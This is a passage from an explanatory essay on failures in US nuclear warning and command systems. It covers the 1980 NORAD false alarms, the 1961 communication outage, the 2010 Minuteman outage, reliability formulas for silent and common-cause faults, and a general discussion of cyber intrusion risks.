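A communications multiplexer assembled these messages for transmission, using sensor data that had been analysed elsewhere. When a 46-cent chip in the multiplexer failed, the device replaced some of the zeros with twos, at random, in different parts of the message and for different command posts. In the common binary codes for digits, 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, which may be why the fault produced twos.

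The posts consequently saw different attacks:

| Date | Strategic Air Command | Pentagon | Backup post in Maryland | NORAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | None | 9,000 | None |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, then 2,020 | 200, then probably 220 | None | None |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 | None |

These numbers come mainly from Brown's memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Nearly all of them contain only twos and zeros. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) points out that the chip failure does not quite explain the 9,000 or the 6.

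The false report of 28 May lasted six seconds and nobody acted on it, although NORAD began a technical investigation. The alarm of 3 June lasted about half an hour. At roughly 2:25 a.m. in Washington, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty controller had sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD said that no sensor had detected a launch. The screen cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard. The screen then showed 2,020 ICBMs. Six minutes later the Pentagon's screen began to show an attack of its own, and at one point a display indicated that 220 ICBMs had already landed.

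The duty officers soon concluded that the data were false. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference at 2:49. Hart and Goldwater explain this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Calling the conference set off further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off and stayed up for several hours. The president's airborne command post had taxied into position earlier in the alarm, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown, but an officer told its crew to hold. The conference ended at 2:57.

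NORAD then installed a "software trap", as Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980) calls it, and returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to reproduce the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June the fault recurred and the trap failed to stop it. Bomber crews started their engines again. Officers did not escalate the alarm to a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day. NORAD switched to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software, but lost some displays used for detailed attack assessment.

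The diagnosis of a faulty chip was uncertain. Brown wrote to Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Outside laboratories examined tarnish on the chip's pins and ruled it out as a cause.

Hart and Goldwater's most important technical finding was that NORAD had no way of knowing what it was transmitting to the other posts. Data reached NORAD's own screen by one route and the other posts through the multiplexer. An officer in Omaha who saw 200 missiles could telephone NORAD and learn that its screen was clear, but NORAD could not see the false message or explain it. If the multiplexer had instead replaced real missile counts with zeros, NORAD would have seen the attack without knowing that its reports to the other posts showed none.

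### The 3 a.m. phone call

Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote in a memoir that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

The National Security Archive's 2012 account placed this on 9 November 1979. Kimball places it on 3 June 1980, which fits better. The November alarm came in the morning, and officials said at the time that it was not urgent enough to notify top leaders, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). The June alarm came in the middle of the night, its numbers jumped from 200 to 2,020, and Odom noted afterwards that he had monitored the conference call and found it "eerie". However, Gates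 blamed the alarm on exercise tapes, a detail from the November alarm, so he may have merged the two events. Odom also had a night call on 3 October 1979, described in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), but it concerned the Mount Hebo radar's false report of a single missile.

### What the repairs would have caught

NORAD's simplest repair was to replace the filler with a message that gave only the state of the line and had no space for missile numbers. A stray two could then no longer make an idle line appear to report an attack, so this change alone would probably have prevented all the alarms of May and June. It would not have prevented the alarm in November, when the system sent a properly formed attack report full of simulated data.

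NORAD also added an error-checking code called a cyclic redundancy check. The sender treats the message's bits as the coefficients of a polynomial *M*(*x*), divides *x*ʳ*M*(*x*) by a fixed polynomial *G*(*x*) of degree *r*, and attaches the remainder to the message. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainders differ. A well-chosen *G* catches every single-bit error, and a randomly garbled message passes only about once in 2ʳ times, or once in 65,536 if *r* is 16. The check would have exposed the twos if the computer calculated the remainder before the message reached the faulty chip, but the false numbers would have passed if it calculated the remainder afterwards. A separate program traced each message through its preparation to confirm that the output matched the input.

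A new display let NORAD's staff see outgoing messages, and an alarm sounded if an attack report went out. Had they been in place on 28 May 1980, they would have revealed the problem within seconds, six days before bomber crews first started their engines. In November 1979, the outgoing messages would have matched the false attack on NORAD's own screen, so comparing the two would not have exposed the error.

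Duty officers at Strategic Air Command had been instructed to alert the bomber and tanker force on any indication of an attack. The new rule required them, in most conditions, to first compare NORAD's report with the data coming directly from the sensors. With this check, crews would not have started their engines on either June date. It also works against any other false data that enter after the direct feed has branched off, including November's. It is weaker against errors like those of March, because a simulated target that enters at a radar or ground station can also appear in the direct feed, and the two will then match.

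A separate $16 million test centre in Colorado Springs was meant to prevent a repeat of the November false alarm. It moved software testing off the live system, as NORAD had wanted before the alarm. Crews still had to test the actual radars, satellites and links, which is what they were doing in March.

### The auditors' findings

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, then the General Accounting Office (GAO), described the November and June failures as preventable and attributed them to procedural errors and too few software checks on outgoing messages. The report also examined earlier causes and described the 427M system as a badly run project. The system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. In 1975, eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices shared responsibility for it, and only one of those offices was at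 NORAD. The Joint Chiefs and the Air Force had made NORAD use standard military computers that were not designed for processing data in real time.

Hart and Goldwater had largely blamed purchasing rules for NORAD's outdated equipment, complaining that the military bought warning computers the same way as payroll computers. The GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused the delays or the false alarms. Changing the rules to speed up purchasing would not have added a check on outgoing messages or moved a test off a live machine.

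Four years later, the head of the GAO returned to Congress and testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher, 1985) that the earlier alarms had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". NORAD had dealt with the faults behind them, but false events continued. New computers due by 1987 would now arrive in 1992 at the earliest. He also reported that NORAD's computers and those at the other three posts did not process data identically, so the same input could produce different assessments. The Air Force had known this since 1980 and had resolved only about half of the differences. Such differences make comparing two displays a less reliable way to detect a fault, because the displays can disagree even when everything is working.

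### Did the human safeguards work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in a real sense "the total system worked properly", because people recognised the data as false and prevented any irrevocable step. They rejected the suggestion that the country had come close to nuclear war. Brown had said much the same after November, praising a design in which human judgement could "override computer mistakes". Brown (1980) argued in *False Missile Alerts* that short missile flight times made a "semi automated" warning system necessary, and that human safeguards would catch every false alarm it produced. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy later used the Senate inquiry to defend American silo missiles against the charge that false alarms had nearly caused a war.

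Good evidence supports this reading. Officers recognised the June errors within two or three minutes. Starting a bomber's engines is reversible, and an attack would have required many more orders. Strategic Air Command's precautions in 1980 were also milder than its routine in the 1950s and 1960s, when it kept armed bombers in the air.

Brown was less reassuring in private, telling Carter on 7 June that the incidents further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He was also determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the June data were false, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

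The political scientist Scott Sagan rejects the official conclusion. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he treats the alarms as "normal accidents" in a complex system and argues that they were symptoms of deeper design problems. In his view, officials avoided learning from the alarms by blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape. He adds that officials might have launched bombers, or worse, if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious political tension.

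Brown put Soviet test launches at about 50 to 60 a year. If each flight lasts 30 minutes, the chance that one overlaps a given 33-minute alarm is roughly 55 × 63 ÷ 525,600, or one in 150. That is small, and most tests flew in harmless directions. But if the Soviet Union tested ten times as often during a crisis, the chance would rise to about one in 15, and officers would have more reason to believe the warning.

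The way people caught the June errors further strengthens Sagan's case. Officers told the Senate investigators that they had relied on the sensors detecting no attack, the illogical attack pattern and the differences between the posts' displays. The last two clues existed only because the chip failed at random. In November the pattern was realistic and the posts' displays showed the same attack, so the sensors were the main evidence that it was false. People performed well in both cases, but the random fault made the June errors easier to catch.

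*Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* doubts that the officers performed so well. They had sensor data showing no attack and still gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers. The article finds no good reason for the threat assessment conference on 3 June, and it questions why Strategic Air Command sounded the alert again on 6 June, when everybody knew the system was producing errors. It attributes these responses to planners' assumption that a Soviet attack could come at any minute, which shaped both the checklists and the officers' judgement.

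Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of launch on warning, was more concerned about what would happen after the warning. He argued that the older safeguard, waiting for confirmation that an attack was under way or had already happened, weakened once planners built launch on warning into the war plan in the late 1970s. Odom had made a similar objection inside the White House in the autumn of 1979. He opposed launching missiles on electronic warnings because the warning systems were not good enough (National Security Archive, 2019).

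After the June alarms, Odom proposed an outside commission, writing in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that the military "cannot be left to review the problems alone". He also wanted command posts and links that could survive a large attack, so that a president could respond when he chose rather than in "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". President Reagan's later directive on nuclear planning nevertheless kept launch on warning as a way to leave Moscow "uncertain".

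## How a warning network can fail without anyone noticing

Officers noticed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 within minutes because missiles appeared on their screens. A fault that stops a warning system from reporting an attack is much harder to notice, because working and broken systems both report no attack when there is none. Engineers call such a fault a latent failure, meaning that it produces no sign until someone tests or needs the failed part.

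Ordinary use exposes most faults in most machines. A driver with bad brakes, for example, finds out at the next junction. But a warning network's main job is to detect a nuclear missile attack, and nobody has ever launched one.

Real events test the satellites more often than the rest of the chain. According to Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing*, American infrared satellites detect about 8,000 events a year, including roughly 200 missile launches. If one stopped detecting them, its operators would probably find out within days. But a single test missile does not test the software that must track hundreds of warheads at once, or the backup links that matter only after the main command post is gone. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, argued that people can trust a complex system only after long use under real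 conditions. As far as the public knew, neither superpower's command system had ever operated with both sides on high alert.

### How long a silent fault lasts

Chemical plants have a similar problem with shutdown valves and alarms that may sit idle for years. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand give the standard formulas for the probability that such equipment will not work when needed.

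Suppose a part fails silently at a constant rate *λ*, and technicians test it at intervals of *T* and repair any fault at once. The chance of a failure in any one interval is about *λT*, if *λT* is small. The failure is equally likely to come early or late in the interval, so it lasts *T*/2 on average before a test finds it. The part is therefore down for about *λT*/2 of the time.

If the part has an identical backup that fails independently, both fail in about (*λT*)² of the intervals. When both fail, the second failure comes, on average, two-thirds of the way through the interval, so the pair is down for an average of one-third of it. The pair is therefore down for about (*λT*)²/3 of the time.

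These formulas assume that the tests find every fault. If they do, a part that fails once in ten years and is tested monthly, so that *λT* is 1/120, is down about 0.4 per cent of the time. If the test misses a tenth of the possible faults, and those remain until technicians replace the part after ten years, the figure rises to about 5 per cent. Testing weekly instead of monthly would barely help, because almost all of that downtime comes from faults the test cannot find.

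### Why a backup helps less than it seems to

A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several supposedly independent parts at once. Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that engineers have no generally accepted definition of the term. Some exclude cascades, in which one part's failure brings down the next. A definition that includes them suits a warning network better, since a commander who has lost every link is cut off either way.

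The usual way to calculate the effect is to assume that a share *β* of all failures hits every copy of the part together. These shared failures behave like those of a single part and add *βλT*/2 to the time the pair is down. The full formula is

[(1 − *β*)*λT*]²/3 + *βλT*/2

With one failure in ten years, monthly tests and a *β* of 10 per cent, the results are:

| Arrangement | Share of time down | Time down per year |
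|---|---|---|
| One part | 0.42% | 37 hours |
| Two fully independent parts | 0.0023% | 12 minutes |
| Two parts with some shared causes | 0.044% | 3.8 hours |

If the two copies fail independently, a backup makes the equipment 180 times less likely to be down when someone needs it. Shared causes of failure add about 0.04 percentage points to the probability that both are down, which cuts the improvement to less than ten times. A third copy lowers the probability of losing all the equipment only from 0.044 to 0.042 per cent.

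No public estimate of *β* exists for a nuclear warning network. A checklist in an international safety standard for industry gives 1 to 10 per cent for sensors, and an older checklist ranges from 0.1 to 30 per cent. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the standard's scores look arbitrary. The model also makes the pessimistic assumption that a shared cause always disables every copy. Even so, at a *β* of 1 per cent, the pair is down almost three times as long as the formula for independent parts predicts.

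Engineers distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, which is what exposes all the parts to that cause, such as a common design, maintenance crew, building or environment. Dual phenomenology removes one coupling factor by using both infrared and radar sensors, but their data may still pass through the same computer or cable. Even different kinds of equipment can share an environment. In May 1967, a series of solar radio bursts disrupted Strategic Air Command's communications with its aircraft, and then the missile-warning radars, according to CBS News.

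### The dead lines of November 1961

Strategic Air Command had discovered a coupling factor of its own six years earlier. The story became public in *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), a Washington Star article now in the CIA's online reading room. According to the article, officers were on duty beneath Omaha at five in the morning, during the Berlin crisis, when lights on a signal board showed that something had gone wrong with the two missile-warning radar stations in the Arctic. The officers knew that an enemy might begin an attack by destroying those stations, and that missiles could land within 15 minutes of crossing the Arctic. They called the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too.

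Either an attack had begun or the equipment had failed, and both seemed unlikely. Intelligence had reported no Soviet preparations for a strike, but the links had duplicate circuits, so in theory the radars and Colorado Springs could not go silent together by accident. Without waiting for an explanation, General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, used the red telephone to his bases to order the alert bombers to taxi to their runways.

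The lines came back after just over four minutes, and nothing had happened to the radars or to Colorado Springs. Fryklund reported that the backup lines "all ran together at one point". The bombers kept moving as a precaution, and twelve and a half minutes after the order, half of the command's bombers were ready to take off. The Pentagon kept the incident secret for months, partly so it could fix the fault before an enemy exploited it.

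He did not give the exact date or cause. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation dates the outage to 24 November 1961 and attributes it to an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado. Disaster-Wise (2014), a blog on disasters, gives the same date but attributes the outage to a telephone technician's error at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road. Both say that the command confirmed by radio that there had been no attack, and the Foundation adds that a B-52 already flying near the Greenland radar station contacted the station. The accounts agree that the supposedly separate lines failed together near Colorado Springs.

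The outage was obvious at once, but the lines shared a route, and that hidden flaw had presumably existed for as long as the lines had. A technician could have tested every line each morning without detecting it, because each line would have worked.

The officers' faith in their backups also made the fault look more like an attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are three lines and each is down 0.1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three will be down together a billionth of the time. If a tenth of each line's failures affect all three at once, they will be down together about a ten-thousandth of the time. An officer who wrongly believes the lines are independent will underestimate the chance of all three failing by accident by a factor of 100,000.

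Fryklund's sources were reassured because Power had moved his forces into position without sending them to fight, and because any bombers that took off would have turned back unless they received a further order. This is a fair defence of a bomber alert, but it does not apply to missiles, which nobody can call back after launch.

### A network that reported its own faults

When the lines to a radar station went dead, Omaha could not tell whether a bomb had destroyed it. The Bomb Alarm System was built to answer that question, though it gave no advance warning of an attack. Western Union, the telegraph company, began designing it in 1959, before the outage. *NUDET, Bomb Alarm and B/C Reporting Systems*, a chapter of an official NORAD history, says it became operational on 1 September 1962, with sensors at 98 places in the continental United States and at the radar sites in Greenland and Alaska.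 The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm* says the system was meant to confirm whether nuclear weapons had exploded, and so to help avoid launching missiles by mistake.

Computers Are Bad's *Bomb Alarm System* (2022) describes three sensors placed in a triangle around each target, about 11 miles from the target's centre and mostly on top of telephone poles. At that distance, a sensor could finish sending its report before the blast wave reached it. Each sensor used photocells to detect the double flash of a nuclear explosion. The first pulse had to be about as bright as the sun and rise and fade within hundredths of a second, and a second pulse had to follow within a second.

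Each sensor sent a steady tone to a nearby relay cabinet as long as it detected no explosion. Atlas Obscura's *In the 1960s, Telegraph Poles Were Equipped With Nuclear Bomb Alarms* also describes this tone, which meant "green". If the sensor detected a double flash, it sent two other tones in sequence instead, which meant "red". If the cabinet received no tone, it reported "yellow", for a fault. Every couple of minutes, a control station sent a query around a loop of cabinets and collected their reports. A cabinet that received no query for two and a half minutes sent a report anyway. If the line broke, only the cabinets beyond the break would do this, so operators could locate the break.

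The steady tone solved much of the problem of silent faults, because a dead sensor no longer looked like a working one that had detected nothing. The designers also made the sensors less likely to fail together. The three sensors around a target reported through three different control stations, so losing one station would not hide an explosion.

A sensor that sent a green signal might still be unable to send a red one, so operators could remotely fire xenon flash bulbs inside it and check that a red message came back. Few parts of a nuclear warning system have ever been tested against the event they were built to detect, but engineers tested three of these sensors against a real nuclear explosion at the Nevada Test Site. The alarms promptly appeared at the Pentagon and at military headquarters.

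The system could still give false signals. According to the museum, lightning, sunlight and electrical surges did not set off the sensors. But when much of the north-eastern United States lost power in November 1965, circuit errors caused two alarms from different cities to show red instead of yellow. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation notes that this pattern fitted a blackout caused by nuclear explosions. The command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, went on full alert, although the military apparently did not. The network also depended on commercial telephone and telegraph lines, the kind of link that had failed in 1961.

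A more serious common cause appeared in Greenland in January 1968. NORAD had three ways to learn whether the radar base at Thule was safe: a direct radio link, the bomb alarm and a radio relay through a B-52 flying nearby. Fire broke out in the B-52, its crew bailed out, and the pilotless aircraft passed over the base before crashing on the ice seven miles away with its nuclear weapons aboard. The conventional explosives in the weapons went off without causing a nuclear explosion, though the Foundation believes that one was possible with weapons of that design. A nuclear explosion from the B-52's weapons would have affected all three checks, turning the bomb alarm red and cutting both radio links, just as a Soviet attack would have.

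### Losing contact with 50 missiles in 2010

A backup can also introduce a new fault. At F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, five underground launch centres share a squadron of 50 Minuteman III missiles. Each centre is normally responsible for ten missiles, but any centre can take over the rest. The centres take turns communicating with the missiles over a shared channel.

In the early hours of 23 October 2010, one of five centres communicating with 50 missiles began transmitting out of turn, and all five lost contact with all 50. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) quotes an Air Force spokesman as saying that the centre had been trying to communicate "in the wrong time slot". Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the result to 50 people trying to talk at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. According to VICE News' *The Plan to Make America's Nukes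 Great Again Could Go Horribly Wrong*, a lieutenant who telephoned for support said that he and his colleagues had "no idea what's happening right now".

Security cameras showed that the missiles were still in their silos. After about 45 minutes, crews isolated the faulty centre and shut it down, which restored contact with the whole squadron, as the general in charge of the missile force explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause*.

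Investigators found that a replacement circuit card in one computer was an eighth of an inch from being fully seated in its slot. A loose card had caused the same problem in 1998. *Missteps plague U.S. nuclear missile force* (Burns, 2013) reports that one recommendation after that incident was to lay a straightedge across the tops of the cards to check that they were level. The investigators wrote that this "may have prevented the situation completely", but some of the 1998 recommendations had never been put in place. In 2011, the Air Force spent more than $10 million on new software and equipment to detect jamming and hold the cards in position.

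John Noonan, a former missile officer, told a panel that he had lost contact with a single missile "maybe three or four times" in 300 shifts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If those were all among the ten missiles his crew normally watched, the chance of losing contact with any given missile during a shift was about one in 850. If such failures were independent, the odds of losing contact with 50 missiles in the same shift would be one in a number with more than 140 digits. The record of isolated failures therefore could not show how likely a shared failure was.

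Officials said that the public had never been in danger and that an airborne command post could still have launched the missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) reported that the backup systems stayed off because the country was not on high alert. But the outage also removed an override. Borja explains that the ground centres normally send the missiles a continuous signal that blocks launch commands from the aircraft, and that they could not send it during the outage. Bruce Blair argued in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* that the crews had lost the ability to detect and cancel an unauthorised launch, though he called this a remote, worst-case scenario. A launch command would still have needed the right codes.

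### Warning spread across many sensors and commands

Warning comes from aircraft radars, listening posts, navies and embassies as well as missile sensors. They all report to the same headquarters, and during a crisis their reports may seem to form a pattern. *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, by the political scientist Paul Bracken, gives the example of the night of 5 November 1956, when Britain and France were attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal and Moscow had threatened both of them. The American military headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down over Syria and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to President Eisenhower, reportedly feared that this information might set off NATO's plan for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

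The objects reported as jets were a flock of swans. The fighters were an escort for the Syrian president, much smaller than reported. The bomber had come down because of mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. No single sensor or command had produced the false picture, so repairing one would not have prevented it.

Bracken accepts that layers of checks make war from a single fault very unlikely in peacetime, and thinks the added complexity of American systems had reduced that danger over 25 years. He worries about several faults occurring together. The overlap formula given earlier, *r*²*t*, supports this concern. If a network doubles its sources of warning and each produces false reports at the old rate, *r* doubles and chance overlaps become four times as common. More sources also give officers more ways to disprove a report, but only if they have time to consult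 them.

In Bracken's view, high alert makes this worse because it tightens the links between the parts. Reports flood in, forces carry out prearranged moves, and some of the usual checks no longer apply. Each side's sensors also watch the other side's forces, so a precaution in one country can become a warning in the other. In April 1978, two Soviet submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. Strategic Air Command raised the alert at several bomber bases and dispersed aircraft. Soviet intelligence apparently detected this, and the submarines soon withdrew. The exchange ended well, but it involved only one kind of threat and took place in a quiet month.

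*NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (Bracken, 2019) extends the analysis of nuclear command systems to at least 18 countries, including the nine with nuclear weapons and others that host them or contribute missile defences and intelligence. With so many countries involved, a false report may pass through several governments, none of which can inspect the sensor that produced it.

### Are such failures normal?

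Bracken's argument has much in common with normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, where one step follows another so fast that people have no time or slack to intervene. He called such accidents normal, even though they may be rare, because they result from how the system is built.

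Scott Sagan, who studied the 1979 and 1980 alarms, applied the theory to nuclear weapons and added the role of politics within organisations. Organisations have goals besides safety, and people who fear blame hide or play down mistakes. He also distrusts answering every accident with another safeguard. The American Scholar's *On the Brink* calls this "the problem of redundancy problem", in which each extra precaution adds complexity and may give operators false confidence. Its example is from August 2007, when crews accidentally loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under a bomber's wing despite many layers of checks.

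High-reliability theorists reply that some organisations run dangerous, complex systems for years with very few serious accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. They attributed the good records to leaders who put safety first, backups in both equipment and people, constant training, and a culture in which junior staff can stop an operation and report errors. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson belongs to neither camp but also judges the nuclear record favourably. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), she attributes the absence of losses from false alarms mostly to very conservative engineering, and she warns against replacing that approach with newer, untrustworthy techniques.

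The absence of an accidental nuclear war is evidence against a very high risk per incident, but it does not settle the dispute, because the world would probably have survived whether that risk was one in 100 or one in a million. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calculates that if each of 20 incidents had carried a one-in-100 chance of disaster, the world would have had an 82 per cent chance of surviving them all. At one in ten, the chance would have been about 12 per cent.

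The individual cases are more informative, but they support different explanations. After 1961 the Pentagon found the shared route and separated the lines, as a high-reliability organisation should. After 1998 the Air Force had a cheap remedy for loose cards but did not fully apply it, a lapse that Sagan's account of competing goals explains better than high-reliability theory does.

High-reliability theory also fits false alarms better than latent failures. A carrier crew lands aircraft every day and learns from each bad landing. Warning officers can learn from false alarms in the same way, but not from missed attacks, because they have never had an attack to detect. Drills and inspections can make up for some of this, but only for faults the organisation has thought to look for.

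Some failures involve no broken part. Borja describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, when software that was working as specified mistook a disturbance during the descent for touchdown and shut off the engines too soon. The formulas for *λ* and *β* leave out such errors and the organisational ones that Sagan describes, so their results are best read as a lower limit on the time a system is down.

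### Testing without raising an alarm

Frequent tests reduce how long a fault can go unnoticed, but a realistic test has to send something like an attack report through the network. Test data reached live displays this way in November 1979. In 1980, a failed chip turned even the filler messages that NORAD sent to check its lines into attack reports.

Suppose each test of a part has one chance in 10,000 of causing a false alarm (an invented figure). For the part that fails silently once in ten years, the choice looks like this:

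| Time between tests | Share of time down | False alarms caused by tests |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.4% | One in about 830 years |
| One day | 0.014% | One in about 27 years |
| One hour | 0.0006% | One in about 14 months |

A network with 100 such parts would have 100 times as many false alarms, or nearly two a week with hourly tests.

Let *q* be the chance that a test causes a false alarm, *a* the cost of a year without the part, and *b* the cost of one false alarm. The yearly cost is then *aλT*/2 + *bq*/*T*, which is lowest when

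*T* = √(2*bq*/*aλ*)

If false alarms become 100 times more harmful and nothing else changes, the best interval between tests becomes ten times longer. But in a crisis, a blind sensor also becomes more dangerous, because an attack is more likely. If both dangers rise by the same factor, the best interval stays the same. An order to suspend all tests during a crisis therefore makes sense only if the danger from false alarms has grown much more than the danger from missing an attack.

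Designers can reduce *q* by giving test messages a form that no display could show as an attack, but such messages leave part of the real path untested. The Bomb Alarm System used a harmless tone for constant checking and occasionally sent a full red signal that an operator was expecting.

Repairs after a test can cause new faults. Borning cites an estimate that 20 to 50 per cent of software fixes introduce a new error, and the card that jammed the network at Warren was a replacement. Still, some faults show up only in realistic tests. Borja reports that in 2015 trials of new terminals for nuclear emergency messages, some messages never arrived and others arrived corrupted.

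Technicians can also test the two parts of a pair at different times. If they check one part at the start of the month and the other in the middle, they will discover a shared failure after a quarter of a month on average, instead of half a month, with the same number of tests. A technician is also less likely to make the same mistake on both parts when the tests fall on separate visits. Testing would not have exposed the shared route of 1961, because each line worked whenever someone tested it, so someone had to trace where the lines ran to find that fault.

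## Cyber intrusion into warning and command systems

Cyber intrusion means entering a computer system without permission to copy or change its data or to stop it from working. Intruders look for the kind of hidden flaw that technicians overlook. The shared cable route of 1961 stayed hidden because nobody had a pressing reason to trace the lines, but someone planning an intrusion would have such a reason.

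American officials have worried about cyber intrusion into these systems since at least 1983, when President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager hacks into NORAD and almost starts a nuclear war. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, repeat the story that he asked his staff whether it could really happen, and that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told him the problem was "much worse than you think". They reason that if a fault has occurred in NORAD's computers by accident, it must be at least technically possible for someone to cause it deliberately. An attacker would still need good intelligence, careful planning and a way to avoid detection.

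### How sabotage differs from an accident

The formulas in the previous section treat failures as random, so a pair of parts that is down for a few hours a year is very unlikely to be down when an attack begins. An intruder, however, can choose when the failure happens. A warning network that an intruder shut down for half an hour would still work for 99.994 per cent of the year, but it would give no warning of an attack launched in that half hour.

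Intruders can also hide what they have done. More frequent testing helps catch worn-out parts, which will probably fail their next test, but it does little to expose sabotaged software, which may pass every test until someone activates the sabotage.

Backups also give less protection against an intruder, who can search for a weakness that the parts share, or enter each part separately and disable them all at once. The share *β* from past accidents can't predict the outcome, which depends on how many parts the intruder has reached.

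### Hiding an attack, faking one and spreading doubt

To suppress a true warning, an intruder has to block every path the warning could take. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five independent paths and the intruder has an 80 per cent chance of blocking each. The chance of blocking all five is about 33 per cent. If all five run through the same software, one intrusion might block them all, in which case the chance would be 80 per cent.

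American planners may have considered disrupting Soviet command systems during the Cold War. Gartzke and Lindsay describe documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, allegedly from a NATO source, about an American programme called CANOPY WING. The programme reportedly aimed, among other things, to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to give false orders using computer-simulated voices. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone would have used it without a simultaneous strike on Soviet nuclear forces, because a blinded enemy would eventually recover and would expect the worst.

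Creating a false warning poses different difficulties. Under dual phenomenology, the intruder would have to fake matching infrared and radar data. Even the realistic test data of November 1979 did not fool officers for long, because the sensors themselves showed no attack. A state also has no obvious reason to convince its enemy that missiles are coming. A third country might have one, however, and an intruder who meant only to spy could cause a false warning by mistake.

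A single visibly successful attack may be enough to make operators distrust a sound system. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider considers attacks on operators' trust the most dangerous kind, and more likely than attacks that disable a command centre. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), she argues that as software combines data from more sources, operators understand less about how it reaches its results. A small manipulation could then lead them to doubt everything on their screens.

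That doubt gives officers more reason to ignore a true alarm and to fear a blank screen, even if nobody has touched the system. In the earlier crisis example, a warning that two sensors had confirmed was real about 56 per cent of the time. If officers also expect an intruder to fake one such warning every ten years, the figure falls to 36 per cent. Now suppose the chance of an attack is 1 per cent before anyone checks the screen, and the network would miss one attack in 1,000. If the screen is blank, the chance that missiles are coming is about one in 100,000. It rises to about one in 1,000 if officers think there is a 10 per cent chance that an intruder would blind the network during an attack.

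### What test teams found in American weapons

Good public evidence about intrusions into NC3 is scarce, but GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed tests of other military systems in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). The Pentagon ran these tests between 2012 and 2017 on weapons still in development. Nearly all the major programmes tested had flaws that could have kept them from carrying out their missions. In one case, two testers broke into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day.

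Many operators did not notice the testers' intrusions. One team worked inside a system for several weeks undetected, and another escaped notice even though it was deliberately "noisy". A third team rebooted a system, which briefly stopped it from doing its job, but the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. On another system, the intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but it was always red and the operators had stopped paying attention to it. Officers who expect computer faults, as NORAD's did by June 1980, could similarly mistake sabotage for a fault.

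Some programme officials objected that the tests were unrealistic because the testers had received inside information. The test organisations replied that real adversaries have other advantages, especially time. One team had 41 hours with its system, whereas a determined state could spend months or years. The reply is persuasive for nuclear systems, which are among the most valuable targets for a foreign intelligence service.

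GAO did not name the weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them belonged to NC3, and the programmes may have fixed the flaws before the weapons entered service. A separate GAO audit, also outside NC3, examined the agency that makes American warheads and its contractors. It produced nine recommendations, including one to create a risk strategy for nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Lindsay quote the public summary of a 2015 audit of NC3 itself, which says only that "known capability gaps or deficiencies remain". According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026), the office opened an audit in January 2026 to assess how effectively the department has reduced cyber risks to high-risk NC3 systems.

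### A weapon that works only while it is secret

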